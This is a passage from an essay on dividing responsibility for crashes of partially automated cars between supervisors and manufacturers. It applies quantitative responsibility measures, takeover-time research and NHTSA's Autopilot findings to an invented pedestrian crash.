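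The manufacturer could foresee crashes of this kind but not this particular one, so its degree of blame depends on how we describe the outcome. Even if every supervisor watches the road, the chance of no deaths in 10,000 encounters is 0.997 to the power of 10,000, which is practically zero. A manufacturer that knew the rates therefore has a tiny degree of blame for releasing the car if the outcome is this particular death, but a degree of almost 1 if the outcome is that an uncaught failure kills somebody.

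### Measuring the supervisor's influence with entropy

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) object that 1/(N + 1) applies only to a known set of actions with a known outcome. A system designer needs to know how much a human will contribute on average across future events. Their ResQu model estimates this by calculating how much of the variation in the system's behavior comes from the human.

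The model measures variation by entropy, which is the average uncertainty about something that can turn out in several ways. If the possible results have probabilities p, the entropy H is the sum of −p × log₂ p over all of them, measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, because we can nearly always predict the result. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0.

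Let Z be what the whole system does and Y what the automation does. H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z to begin with, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know Y. Douer and Meyer attribute the remainder to the human and define the human's share as

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) ÷ H(Z)

The share is 0 if the automation's behaviour completely determines the result, and 1 if it has no bearing on the result.

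In the worked crash, Y is whether the automation brakes in time and Z is whether the car does. Take a supervisor who watches the road. When the automation brakes, the car brakes, and no uncertainty remains. When the automation fails, which happens in 1% of encounters, the supervisor brakes in time with a probability of 0.7. The uncertainty in those encounters is

−(0.7 × log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.3) = 0.881 bits

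Averaged over all encounters, H(Z|Y) is 0.01 × 0.881 = 0.00881 bits. The car fails to brake in 30 of 10,000 encounters, so the total uncertainty H(Z) is

−(0.003 × log₂ 0.003 + 0.997 × log₂ 0.997) = 0.0295 bits

The supervisor's share is 0.00881 ÷ 0.0295, or about 0.30. For a supervisor who looks away, the same steps give 0.00722 ÷ 0.0672, or about 0.11. The table adds two more invented catch rates.

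| Silent failures the supervisor catches | Pedestrians hit in 10,000 encounters | Uncertainty left once we know what the automation did (bits) | Total uncertainty (bits) | Supervisor's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 0.0808 | 0 |
| 20% (looking away) | 80 | 0.00722 | 0.0672 | 0.11 |
| 70% (watching) | 30 | 0.00881 | 0.0295 | 0.30 |
| 95% | 5 | 0.00286 | 0.0062 | 0.46 |

This is a perverse guide to fault. Looking away cuts the supervisor's share by almost two thirds while more than doubling the number of pedestrians hit, and a supervisor who slept through every journey would have no share at all. The arithmetic is sound, but it measures influence. A supervisor who never intervenes has no influence on what the car does, and one who often rescues it has a lot. That influence doesn't have to improve the driving. A person who braked or accelerated at random would have a share of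 1 if those inputs always took effect.

Measuring influence is useful for Douer and Meyer's purpose, which was to check whether a human who is formally in charge makes any real difference. Their main example is an autonomous weapon whose operator has the final word on every target. In their calculations, the operator's share fell below 20% once the automation was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), they tested the model in two laboratory experiments in which people classified items with the help of better or worse automated aids. The predicted shares correlated strongly with participants' actual influence and with how responsible they felt. The predictions were inaccurate when participants who were bad at the task had a much better aid, because these participants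 relied on the aid too little and so had more influence than they should have had.

A low share can also be a sign of good judgement. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) studies a cheese factory in Israel where an operator presses a button to flush a milk tank with detergent when a sensor reports that the tank is empty. The report is false about once in 4,000 times. Operators can also go by memory, which they estimate to be right 90% of the time, but even when they doubt a report, the tank is empty in 99.8% of cases. Flushing a tank that still holds milk costs about 5,000 shekels, and going to check an empty one costs about 750. The best policy is therefore to act on every report. An operator who does so adds nothing to what the sensor determines, and has a share of 0. ResQu thus gives this operator a low score, as it does the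 supervisor in the worked crash, who neglects a dangerous machine.

The share also depends on which encounters we average over. Over all 10,000, most of the variation comes from the automation. But in the 100 encounters where the automation fails silently, it does the same thing every time, so all the variation comes from the supervisor, whose share is 1. The fatal encounter belongs to both groups, and the formula gives no reason to prefer either.

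Finally, the model does not account for time. Douer and Meyer found that an operator who must approve each engagement and one who can only veto it may have the same share of responsibility, because both receive the same information. In a car, a person who must act within 3.75 seconds is in a very different position from one the car waits for. In the worked crash example, this difference affects the result only through the catch rate.

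### Applying the model to a single event

A court has to judge a single crash, but ResQu cannot give a figure for one. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) explains that a single crash provides only one observed value for each variable, which is not enough to calculate the probabilities that entropy requires. The paper proposes two other measures for such cases.

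The first is the person's share in forming the beliefs behind the decision. It compares the beliefs that the person should have reached from all the available information with those that would have followed from the system's information alone, and from the person's own observations alone. If D is the distance between two sets of beliefs, the share is

D(all, system's) ÷ [D(all, system's) + D(all, own)]

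Suppose the supervisor was looking at a phone and knew only that the car had given no warning, which suggested that all was well. All the supervisor's information then came from the car, so the first distance and the supervisor's share are both 0, and looking away has again lowered the score.

The second measure is how reasonable the action was, given what the person knew. It compares the expected benefit of the chosen action, U(chosen), with that of the best one available, U(best):

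e^U(chosen) ÷ e^U(best)

The best action scores 1 and worse ones score less. Unlike degree of blame, this measure takes the stakes into account. If a death is more than a hundred times as bad as braking needlessly, a supervisor who sees the pedestrian should brake even when 99% sure that the car will stop, so waiting would get a low score. But the supervisor in the worked crash did not know that there was a pedestrian, so not braking was reasonable given what they knew. The measure therefore gives an attentive supervisor who hesitates a lower score than one who never looked up. To avoid this, we would have to assess the earlier decision to pick up the phone, or base the score on the information that the supervisor should have had.

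The reasonableness score also depends on the units. An action that is 1 unit worse than the best one scores e⁻¹, or 0.37. If the units were a tenth of the size, the same gap would be 10 units and the score would be about 0.00005. Someone therefore has to set the scale before the score can be interpreted, for example by studying how consistently people choose the better of two options.

### Comparing road users by the room they leave each other

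Traffic creates a difficulty for any test that imagines away an action. A driver cannot simply not act, because a car that does nothing is still moving or still in the way. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, therefore compare what a road user did with an expected move, which they call the *move de rigueur*. They measure how many safe options each road user leaves the others. If n(actual) is the number of moves that B could make without a collision, given what A did, and n(expected) is the number B would have had if A had made the expected move, then A's causal responsibility towards B is

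[n(expected) − n(actual)] ÷ n(expected)

with values limited to the range from −1 to 1. A score of 1 means that A left B no safe move at all. A negative score means that A gave B more room than the norm required, which George and colleagues call being courteous.

They work through an example with two vehicles on a lane divided into cells. If the left-hand vehicle stays where it is, the right-hand one has six safe moves. If the left-hand vehicle moves one cell to the right, the other has only five. When the norm is to stay still, that move scores (6 − 5) ÷ 6, or 0.17, which means the left-hand vehicle has restricted its neighbour. When the norm is instead to keep traffic flowing by moving two cells to the right, following it would have left the neighbour four safe moves. The same one-cell move then scores (4 − 5) ÷ 4, or −0.25, which means the left-hand vehicle has left its neighbour more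 safe moves than the norm would have.

Because real vehicles don't move in cells, *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) measures the range of safe accelerations, in any direction and up to a maximum strength, instead of counting moves. In one example, a robot makes a U-turn across the path of a pedestrian, who slows down. The robot scores 0.3 because it reduces the pedestrian's safe options by 30%, and the pedestrian scores −0.1 because they increase the robot's safe options by 10%.

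In the worked crash, the car's score depends on which move is expected of it. In most of their 2025 examples, George and colleagues expect everyone to keep the same speed and direction. The car did that, so it would score 0 for running over a pedestrian. In their 2023 paper, they prevent this by requiring that nobody would collide if everyone made the expected moves. If the car is expected to brake, it scores above 0, provided that braking would have left the pedestrian more ways to stay safe.

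Even then, the score applies to the car as a whole. The method compares road users that each occupy their own space and choose their own movements, whereas the supervisor and the automation share one vehicle with one path. It can help divide responsibility between the car and the pedestrian, or between two cars, but not between a driver and the driver's own car. George and colleagues also leave out beliefs and anything that happened before the short period they analyse, so the supervisor's decision to pick up a phone does not count.

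The method also handles surplus causes poorly. In one of the 2025 examples, a vehicle stands still while two others accelerate towards it from opposite sides, so it cannot escape. Each attacker scores 0, because the other would have hit the vehicle anyway. Chockler and Halpern's measure would give each attacker 1/2, which is closer to what most people would think.

### Comparing an action with what should have happened instead

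Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, also define blameworthiness by comparison, but they compare probabilities of harm. An action is blameworthy to the extent that it makes a bad outcome more likely than a reference action would have. If the reference action would have been at least as risky, the blameworthiness is 0.

This corrects ResQu's perverse result. In the example crash, the probability of hitting the pedestrian is 0.008 if the supervisor looks away and 0.003 if the supervisor watches. Compared with watching, looking away has a blameworthiness of 0.008 − 0.003 = 0.005. Inattention now raises the score because the reference action is what the supervisor was supposed to do.

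Qi and colleagues mainly use the formula to judge the decision to introduce an AI system, comparing it with unaided human work. To apply the formula to the manufacturer, suppose that attentive people driving without automation would hit the pedestrian in 50 of 10,000 encounters, a probability of 0.005. If supervisors watch the road, the automated car hits 30, and selling it has a blameworthiness of 0. If they look away, it hits 80, and the blameworthiness is 0.008 − 0.005 = 0.003. The manufacturer's blameworthiness therefore depends on how it should have expected its customers to behave. Qi and colleagues would also reduce the blameworthiness if the automation saved money or effort, but they do not say by how much.

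One of their case studies shows how much the choice of baseline matters. They replaced one of two human essay graders with the language model GPT-4 and measured how well the combined grades agreed with the correct ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The result was 0.478, and they reported a blameworthiness of 1 − 0.478 = 0.522. They were comparing the new arrangement with perfect agreement, although their definition calls for a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. That would have been grading by two humans, who also disagree at times.

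Qi and colleagues use a set of rules for individual errors in systems where an AI decides most cases alone and flags the ones it is unsure about for a human to decide. They call an error avoidable if a human working alone would have got the case right, and inevitable otherwise.

| Type of error | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| Inevitable, flagged by the AI | The human who decided the case |
| Inevitable, not flagged | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |
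| Avoidable | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |

Researchers tested the rules on chest X-rays that might show pneumonia, using a weak image classifier as the AI and a stronger one in place of a doctor. The system made 158 errors, of which 73 were avoidable and 85 were inevitable. The weak classifier had flagged only two of the inevitable errors. Under the rules, the simulated doctor is responsible for those two, and the AI and its designers are responsible for the other 156.

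Blaming the AI for the 83 errors that were inevitable but not flagged is debatable, because the stand-in doctor would have got them wrong even if the AI had flagged them. Qi and colleagues accept that this blame seems counterintuitive, but they argue that a responsible AI should, among other things, always consider whether human help might reduce the risk. That is a reason for saying that the AI neglected a duty, but it does not show that the neglect caused the errors, so the rule brings role responsibility into what looks like a causal calculation.

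Under a literal reading of the rules, the supervisor would not be responsible for the worked crash, because the automation failed without flagging anything. Responsibility would fall on the AI and the designer of the warnings, and the manufacturer would answer for both, whether or not a person driving alone would have hit the pedestrian. But the rules suit a system in which the human waits to be asked, as at Level 3, whereas a Level 2 supervisor has to watch without being asked. The underlying principle that we should judge each party by what it ought to have known still applies at Level 2. A supervisor who had been watching would have known that the car was not slowing, and a manufacturer that had tested the car properly would have known how often it failed without warning.

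### What the measures can settle, and what they take for granted

The table shows the results for the example crash. The last column lists what someone has to decide or find out before doing the calculation.

| Measure | Supervisor | Automation or manufacturer | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1 for not braking | 1 for not braking | A list of the relevant variables |
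| Degree of blame | 0.01 for not braking, if 99% sure that the car would | Tiny for this death, almost 1 for some death | Whose beliefs count, and which outcome |
| ResQu | 0.30 if watching, 0.11 if looking away | 0.70 or 0.89 | Stable, known probabilities, and a set of encounters |
| Reduction in safe options | No separate score | No separate score | An expected move for every road user |
| Added probability of harm | 0.005 for looking away | 0 or 0.003 for selling the car | A reference action, and known probabilities |

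The measures are most reliable for ruling out a party's contribution. If a party's action made no difference under any plausible model, as with the automation's steering in the bad-intervention variant, that party has no causal share. The measures can also guide design. With the invented rates, if supervisors who look away watched the road instead, the number of pedestrians hit per 10,000 encounters would fall from 80 to 30. Halving the automation's failure rate while they still looked away would reduce it only to 40.

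None of these measures shows what percentage of the responsibility for this death belongs to the supervisor. Only ResQu and the Shapley value produce shares that add up to 1, and neither measures fault. Whether shares should follow causal contribution is a question of principle that can't be settled with a formula. The measures that come closest to ordinary judgements of fault do so because someone has supplied a norm, such as that supervisors should watch the road or that cars should brake for pedestrians, so anyone who disputes the norm will also dispute the score.

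Estimating the probabilities is a more practical obstacle. In 10,000 encounters, a manufacturer would see only about 100 silent failures, and a catch rate estimated from 100 cases could easily be wrong by nine percentage points in either direction. Watchful supervisors would have a ResQu share of 0.26 if their true catch rate were 60%, and 0.35 if it were 80%. Collecting more data helps only if the rates stay constant during that time, as ResQu assumes. A software update can change how often the automation fails, and supervisors may pay less attention as they come to trust it. Douer and Meyer recommend calculating the share only for periods in which behaviour is stable, and testing how much it changes under different assumptions.

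## Testing whether the supervisor could have prevented it

A supervisor who could not have stopped the car in time does not deserve blame for failing to stop it, whether or not the public agrees, because blame requires some control over the outcome. The worked crash represents this ability with invented catch rates of 70% for supervisors who watch the road and 20% for those who look away. Experiments with real drivers help explain why distracted supervisors miss failures and why attentive ones sometimes do too.

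### The time available and the time needed

In the example crash, the supervisor has 3.75 seconds to notice the pedestrian, realise that the car will not brake, and respond. We judge whether the supervisor could have prevented the crash by comparing this with the time each step takes.

Drivers also have to notice and respond to danger in ordinary driving, and experts who reconstruct accidents for courts have standard figures for how long this takes. Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, explain that reaction time is counted from the moment the driver must have recognised the danger. Drivers then take about 0.45 seconds to process what they see and 0.15 to 0.3 seconds to move a foot to the brake. A surprised driver in an urgent situation needs 0.8 to 1.3 seconds in total, including the time the brakes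 take to build up force. Someone driving by hand who noticed the pedestrian at once would therefore have more than two seconds to spare.

A supervisor also has to realise that the car will not brake. A person driving by hand knows that the car will hit the pedestrian unless they brake, but a supervisor has good reason to expect the car to stop by itself. The main evidence of a silent failure is that the car has not started to slow down by the time it normally would have. The harder the automation usually brakes, the later it can start. The table uses four invented braking rates and assumes that the automation brakes as late as each rate allows.

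| Automation's usual braking | Distance it needs to stop | Braking normally starts after | Time then left for the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 100 m | 0 s | 3.75 s |
| 3 m/s² | 67 m | 1.67 s | 2.08 s |
| 4 m/s² | 50 m | 2.5 s | 1.25 s |
| 5 m/s² | 40 m | 3 s | 0.75 s |

A supervisor who waits for the car to start braking still has time to react if it usually brakes gently, but 0.75 seconds is too little if it usually brakes late and hard. The supervisor could avoid this problem by braking for every pedestrian without waiting, but in 99 of 100 encounters the car would have stopped by itself. The manufacturer's choice of braking style therefore affects what the supervisor can do.

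### Takeovers that the car requests

In most experiments, the car asks the driver to take over with a sound, a light or a vibration. Researchers measure takeover time from the request, or from a critical event on the road, to the driver's first deliberate input. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

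Drivers took over more slowly when they had more time. The mean takeover time was 2.25 seconds in urgent situations, most of which left at most 8 seconds before a collision, and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to motivation as well as ability, since a driver with time to spare may check the mirrors or adjust the seat first. A driver who took over slowly in an experiment with little urgency may therefore have been able to do it faster.

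Within the same experiments, drivers took an average of 1.33 seconds longer to take over when they were using a handheld device, but only 0.29 seconds longer when they were doing a visual task that left their hands free. They were about a second faster the second time they had to take over.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that we can apply to conditions like those in the worked crash: a Level 2 car, an urgent situation and no request. The model gives an average of e^(1.062 − 0.466), or about 1.8 seconds, for a supervisor who is watching, and about 2.5 seconds for one who is looking at a handheld phone. Both averages are well below 3.75 seconds, which seems to suggest that even a distracted supervisor should usually catch the failure.

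The averages are misleading here. They leave out participants who never reacted, and only 34 of the 520 averages came from conditions without a request to take over. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and participants often had to take over several times. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the likelihood of a crash, which depends on the slowest drivers.

Takeover times vary widely around the average. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles about takeovers, mainly from Level 3 automation, and found no single takeover time that applies to all situations. The times are typically right-skewed, so some drivers take much longer than average. In one experiment listed in the review, young drivers with no other task took an average of 2.58 seconds (standard deviation 0.97) after an audible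 request in light traffic, and 3.52 seconds (standard deviation 1.17) in dense traffic. If the times followed a log-normal curve, a common right-skewed shape, about 11% of these drivers would need more than 3.75 seconds in light traffic and about 36% in dense traffic.

The type of hazard also matters. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) tested 38 drivers in a simulator that asked them aloud to take over because a pedestrian had walked into the road or a stopped vehicle was blocking a lane. Measured from their first input, drivers took about 15 seconds to get past the pedestrian and 6.5 seconds less to get past the stopped vehicle. They also braked harder and less steadily for the pedestrian. Holding a conversation or doing a memory exercise did not measurably change how long the manoeuvre took, but both tasks left the drivers' eyes free, so this does not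 show that phones are harmless. Because the measurement began only once the driver had acted, it also does not show who would have braked within 3.75 seconds. Still, the difference between the two hazards is a reason not to assume that a catch rate measured with stopped cars also holds for pedestrians.

### Failures without a warning

A driver who gets a takeover request knows that something is wrong and that they must act. In a silent failure, the supervisor has to work out both. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) tested silent failures with 20 people who supervised a simulated car on bends. Each person completed 192 short trials in which the steering developed an error, sometimes a negligible one, and the car began to drift. Participants kept the car on the road almost every time.

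The conditions were favourable, because there was no traffic and participants were looking ahead and knew that the steering might fail. From the results, Mole and colleagues predicted that if the car would leave its lane 2 seconds after the failure, attentive drivers would take over too late in 1.3% of cases, and drivers doing a listening task in 4.4%. They then added a delay of one second, roughly the difference that Zhang and colleagues had found between a first and a second takeover. With this delay, which surprise alone could cause, they predicted that more than 75% of failures on typical British bends, at 60 or 70 mph, would end with the car outside its lane.

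Mole and colleagues also found that one person's responses varied more from failure to failure than average responses varied from person to person. Evidence that a supervisor is generally quick is therefore little help in judging whether they could have caught a particular failure.

A supervisor may also have nothing to react to until it is too late. In a simulator study with 32 drivers, Paula and colleagues reproduced how real Volkswagen and Tesla systems can drift out of their lane on tight bends. On one bend, the car crossed the centre line towards an oncoming vehicle, and a warning appeared about a third of a second later. None of the 31 drivers who had left the automation on kept the car in its lane. They were paying attention and reacted quickly, but they saw no need to act until the car reached the line. Their steering reactions took roughly 1.2 to 1.7 seconds, compared with 0.6 to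 1.2 seconds in manual driving, partly because 29 of them had to put their hands back on the wheel.

A supervisor may see a hazard and still not act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), researchers ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. After the drivers had supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes, the car in front moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders to supervise kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers also tried explaining the system's limits. Even so, 21 drivers crashed while looking at the object and 55 did not. *How do we know the driver is in the loop* (Ljung Aust, 2020) reports the same figures. The researchers concluded from the experiments that engagement in driving depends on understanding the need to act as well as looking at the threat.

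The 28% crash rate is close to the invented figure of 30% for the share of failures that watching supervisors miss in the worked crash. The similarity makes the 30% plausible but does not confirm it, because the obstacles and warning signs were different.

### Why reliable automation weakens supervision

Azimi and colleagues note that vigilance, the ability to keep paying attention when little happens, declines during long periods of passive monitoring. Automating the easy parts of a job can also make the remaining parts harder, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". When a car handles routine driving, its supervisor has to deal with rare emergencies with less practice and less awareness of what has just happened on the road.

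*Automation Expectation Mismatch* states that better automation leads drivers to pay less attention and makes them less capable of resuming control. In Paula and colleagues' simulator, almost all the drivers had taken their hands off the wheel after less than 9 km without a fault.

Better automation can still make the roads safer overall, even if it makes supervisors less effective. Suppose an update to the car in the worked crash cut silent failures from 100 to 10 in 10,000 encounters, but supervisors who were watching came to trust the car so much that they caught only 40% of these failures instead of 70%. The car would hit 6 pedestrians instead of 30, but each supervisor would be less able to prevent a crash when the car did fail. A manufacturer therefore cannot assume that supervisors will keep catching the same share of failures as the automation improves.

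### How long hazards were visible in Autopilot crashes

Real crashes can show whether supervisors had time to act. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, investigated Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system (case EA22-002). Fortune (2022) reported NHTSA's early findings on crashes into emergency vehicles and similar scenes. Where there was video, drivers should have seen the vehicles an average of 8 seconds before impact. Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact on average, too late to help the driver. Many drivers had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, but did nothing to avoid the crash.

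NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 reported crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, and these crashes killed 14 people in total. For 109 of the 211, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver.

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
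| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

The pedestrian in the worked crash becomes visible 5 seconds before impact, and slightly more than half of these drivers had at least that long. In 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. NHTSA concluded that attentive drivers could have avoided many of the crashes. In one of the crashes, in North Carolina, a Tesla travelling at highway speed hit and seriously injured a child getting off a school bus. According to NHTSA, an attentive driver would have seen both the bus and the child in time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

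These figures show that the drivers had an opportunity to intervene, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that they could have prevented the crashes. The test-track drivers also had the object in view, and more than a quarter still crashed. NHTSA's data would not distinguish a driver who was looking at a phone from one who was watching but expected the car to stop, because neither braked. The data also leave out every failure that a supervisor caught, so they can't show how often supervisors catch failures.

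### Limiting responsibility to what the supervisor could do

Engineers who design vehicles that share control with people have a framework that relates ability to responsibility. It distinguishes four concepts:

- Ability is having the skill and means, including enough time, to perceive a situation, choose an action and carry it out.
- Authority is what someone is allowed to do.
- Control is actually influencing what happens.
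- Responsibility is a duty that someone receives in advance, and for which others hold them to account afterwards.

The framework's main rule is that nobody should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority or ability. For example, when a parent and a small child cross a busy road, the parent decides when to go and is responsible for the result, because the child cannot judge the traffic.

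In the worked crash, the supervisor had the authority to brake at any time, but their ability was more limited, since even supervisors who watch the road miss 30 of every 100 silent failures. Making the supervisor responsible for catching every failure would therefore break the rule. The manufacturer cannot fix this with a larger brake pedal or a more strongly worded manual unless those changes help people brake in time.

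The rule is less clear for a single crash because a catch rate describes only general ability. A supervisor who catches most of a vehicle's errors may still have had no chance to prevent a particular crash.

In the variant where the supervisor grabs the wheel and steers into the pedestrian, the supervisor could have prevented the death by leaving the wheel alone. By the framework's rule, the car gave them too much authority, because it let them override steering that was better than theirs. But a car that blocked such overrides would also prevent supervisors from correcting its steering when it was wrong, and it could not always distinguish the two situations. Supervisors may also override the car by accident. In its detailed analysis, NHTSA found 55 crashes in which drivers appeared to have accidentally switched off Autopilot's steering while its speed control stayed on. They may not have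 known that they were supposed to be steering.

### The chance that watching would have saved this pedestrian

We can estimate whether the failure in the worked crash was one that the supervisor could have caught. Out of 100 silent failures, supervisors who look away miss 80 and supervisors who watch miss 30. This crash is one of the 80. If watching would have prevented 50 of those 80 crashes, the chance that it would have prevented this one is

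(0.8 − 0.3) ÷ 0.8 = 0.625, or 62.5%

The result is lower than the 70% catch rate because the supervisor missed this failure while looking away, which rules out the 20 failures that are easy enough to catch even then.

The calculation assumes that watching accounts for the entire difference between the two catch rates. The 62.5% would be too high if, for example, people who look at phones also react more slowly when they are watching. It would be too low if supervisors mostly look away on open roads where pedestrians are easy to see.

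It also assumes that watching never makes a supervisor miss a failure they would otherwise have caught. But a distracted supervisor who glances up and sees a pedestrian might brake in alarm, while one who has been watching the car drive well might trust it for a moment too long. Allowing for such exceptions raises the estimate. At the extreme, watching supervisors would miss all 20 of the failures that distracted supervisors catch, so their 70 catches would all be among the other 80. The chance would then be 70 ÷ 80, or 87.5%. With these catch rates, the answer therefore lies between 62.5% and 87.5%.

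Finally, the result is sensitive to the rates, which have to fit this supervisor and this encounter. If supervisors who were watching caught only 50% of silent failures, the chance that watching would have saved the pedestrian would fall to (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ 0.8, or 37.5%, so the pedestrian would probably have died anyway. The experiments do not measure the catch rate precisely enough to rule out a rate that low for a real car.

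The 62.5% is the probability that watching would have made a difference. It does not mean that the supervisor bears 62.5% of the responsibility and the manufacturer 37.5%, because the death required the automation's failure whether or not watching would have helped.

### When the supervisor caused the inability

Looking at the phone left the supervisor with only a 20% chance of catching the failure. Limiting responsibility to what the supervisor could have prevented therefore seems to reward inattention, as the ResQu scores did.

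The solution is to apply the test to an earlier moment, when the supervisor picked up the phone and could have left it alone. They resemble Lauwaert and Oimann's driver with epilepsy, who knowingly took a risk before losing control. Accident reconstruction uses a similar principle. According to Paula and colleagues, experts must assume the reaction times of an ideal, attentive driver, and a slower reaction can increase the driver's share of the fault. In the example crash, the supervisor's ability should therefore be 70%, the figure for a supervisor who is watching, rather than 20%.

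This makes the supervisor responsible only for failures they could have prevented if they had kept watching. Picking up the phone was careless, but it is not why they were unable to prevent failures they would have missed anyway.

The car's design may also have contributed to the supervisor's inability to prevent the crash. NHTSA found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, and said that this gap led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes. Drivers crashed even when they had satisfied the car's attention checks. Autopilot also resisted manual steering and switched its own steering off when drivers adjusted the wheel, which could discourage them from taking part in the driving. Tesla issued a recall in December 2023 to address the insufficient controls. Looking at a phone is still the driver's choice, but the car's design can make that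 choice more likely.

Suppose instead that the supervisor had no phone and was facing the road, but their mind had wandered. No earlier decision is then obviously to blame, because people do not usually decide to let their minds wander and may not notice when it happens. Long periods of monitoring also make mind-wandering more likely. The supervisor might still be at fault for ignoring signs of tiredness, or for continuing to use the automation after noticing that they could not concentrate. Otherwise, it is much harder to say that they caused their own inability.

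If supervisors whose minds have wandered catch 45% of silent failures, another invented figure, they miss 55%, and the chance that full attention would have saved the pedestrian changes to (0.55 − 0.3) ÷ 0.55, or about 45%. This assumes that the 70% catch rate is for people who are concentrating. If a researcher measured it by checking where people were looking, the sample would have included some whose minds had wandered, and their lapses would account for part of the 30% that watching supervisors miss. By that standard, the supervisor did what watching supervisors normally do, and the failure to brake reflects the limits of human supervision more than a personal fault.

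## Establishing what the supervisor and the manufacturer owed

Someone who fails to prevent a crash is at fault only if they neglected something they owed to other people. A supervisor may miss a pedestrian because they were looking at a phone or because their mind wandered, but looking at a phone is much more clearly a neglect of duty. The manufacturer also had duties, most of which it had to perform before anyone drove the car.

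### Where the supervisor's duties come from

In the example crash, the supervisor's duty to watch the road comes partly from their role. SAE's definition of Level 2 describes that role but cannot oblige anyone to perform it. The supervisor has a moral reason to perform it because other people depend on them. A pedestrian cannot check whether an approaching car has detected them, and if it has not, only the supervisor can brake.

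People who take on such a role should also find out whether they can perform it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the example of a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision avoidance system. The pilot can override the system, but should check beforehand that the cockpit will let them do what they may have to do. A pilot who later cannot avoid a collision may be responsible because they skipped this check. No pilot can inspect everything, so designers have a duty to make the check possible. We could similarly expect a supervisor to learn which hazards the automation tends to miss, if the manufacturer supplies this information.

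Terms of use may also create duties, but they are a weak reason for making the owner answer for everything the car does. Suppose that when the owner of the car in the worked crash first switched on the automation, the car displayed a message saying that the driver must watch the road and accepts responsibility for any crash. Pressing "accept" was a promise, and it is good evidence that the owner knew the terms. But the pedestrian accepted nothing, so the agreement cannot reduce what the manufacturer owes to pedestrians. A friend who borrows the car may never see the message. Attentive supervisors also miss 30 in 100 silent failures, whether or not they have pressed "accept".

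The supervisor also has a duty to watch because failures are foreseeable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin, because they knew the method was random. A supervisor who looks away while using automation that sometimes misses pedestrians is in a similar position, as long as they knew about these failures or could easily have found out. An instruction to keep watching suggests that the car can fail, but an advertisement showing relaxed drivers may suggest that it can't.

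None of this gives the supervisor a duty to prevent every crash. They owe attention and a reasonable attempt to intervene.

### Whether it is fair to require intervention

Even this limited duty may be unfair if people cannot reliably fulfil it. In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) accept a duty to intervene in cars that drive at least as safely as the average person, for as long as intervening saves lives. If such cars reduced accidents by 15% and watchful drivers lowered the death rate by another 15%, drivers would be morally obliged to watch. The duty would cover only dangers that a driver could reasonably be expected to anticipate and react to in time. The invented rates in the worked crash easily meet the requirement that watching makes people safer, since it reduces the number of pedestrians hit in 10,000 encounters from 80 to 30.

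Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin doubt that the supervisor's duty to stay alert and intervene will remain fair as automation improves. Between 2005 and 2009, cars in Germany had about one accident involving injury for every 1.46 million km. If automated cars did better, an otherwise idle person would have to stay alert for a danger that arises perhaps once in 2 million km. Someone who travels 15,000 km a year would take about 133 years to cover that distance. People might also override the car when nothing was wrong, causing more accidents than they prevented.

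Simester and von Hirsch, who write about the limits of criminal law, argue that official condemnation must be true because people have a right not to be falsely labelled as wrongdoers. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin extend this moral argument to drivers, arguing that a state defames someone by blaming them for causing a death through inattention when they never had a real chance to prevent it. They therefore see a duty to intervene as an interim solution, which becomes indefensible once people can no longer intervene effectively.

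This objection is weaker if the accusation describes the fault accurately. The supervisor in the worked example was looking at a phone instead of the road, and saying so is not defamatory. Saying that their inattention caused the death is riskier, because the chance that watching would have prevented it may be as low as 62.5%, even if we accept the invented catch rates. Separating the fault from its consequences does not help with duties that nobody can fulfil, such as concentrating for hours on a car that almost never makes a mistake, but any supervisor can fulfil the duty to put down a phone.

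### Sharing the cost among everyone who uses such cars

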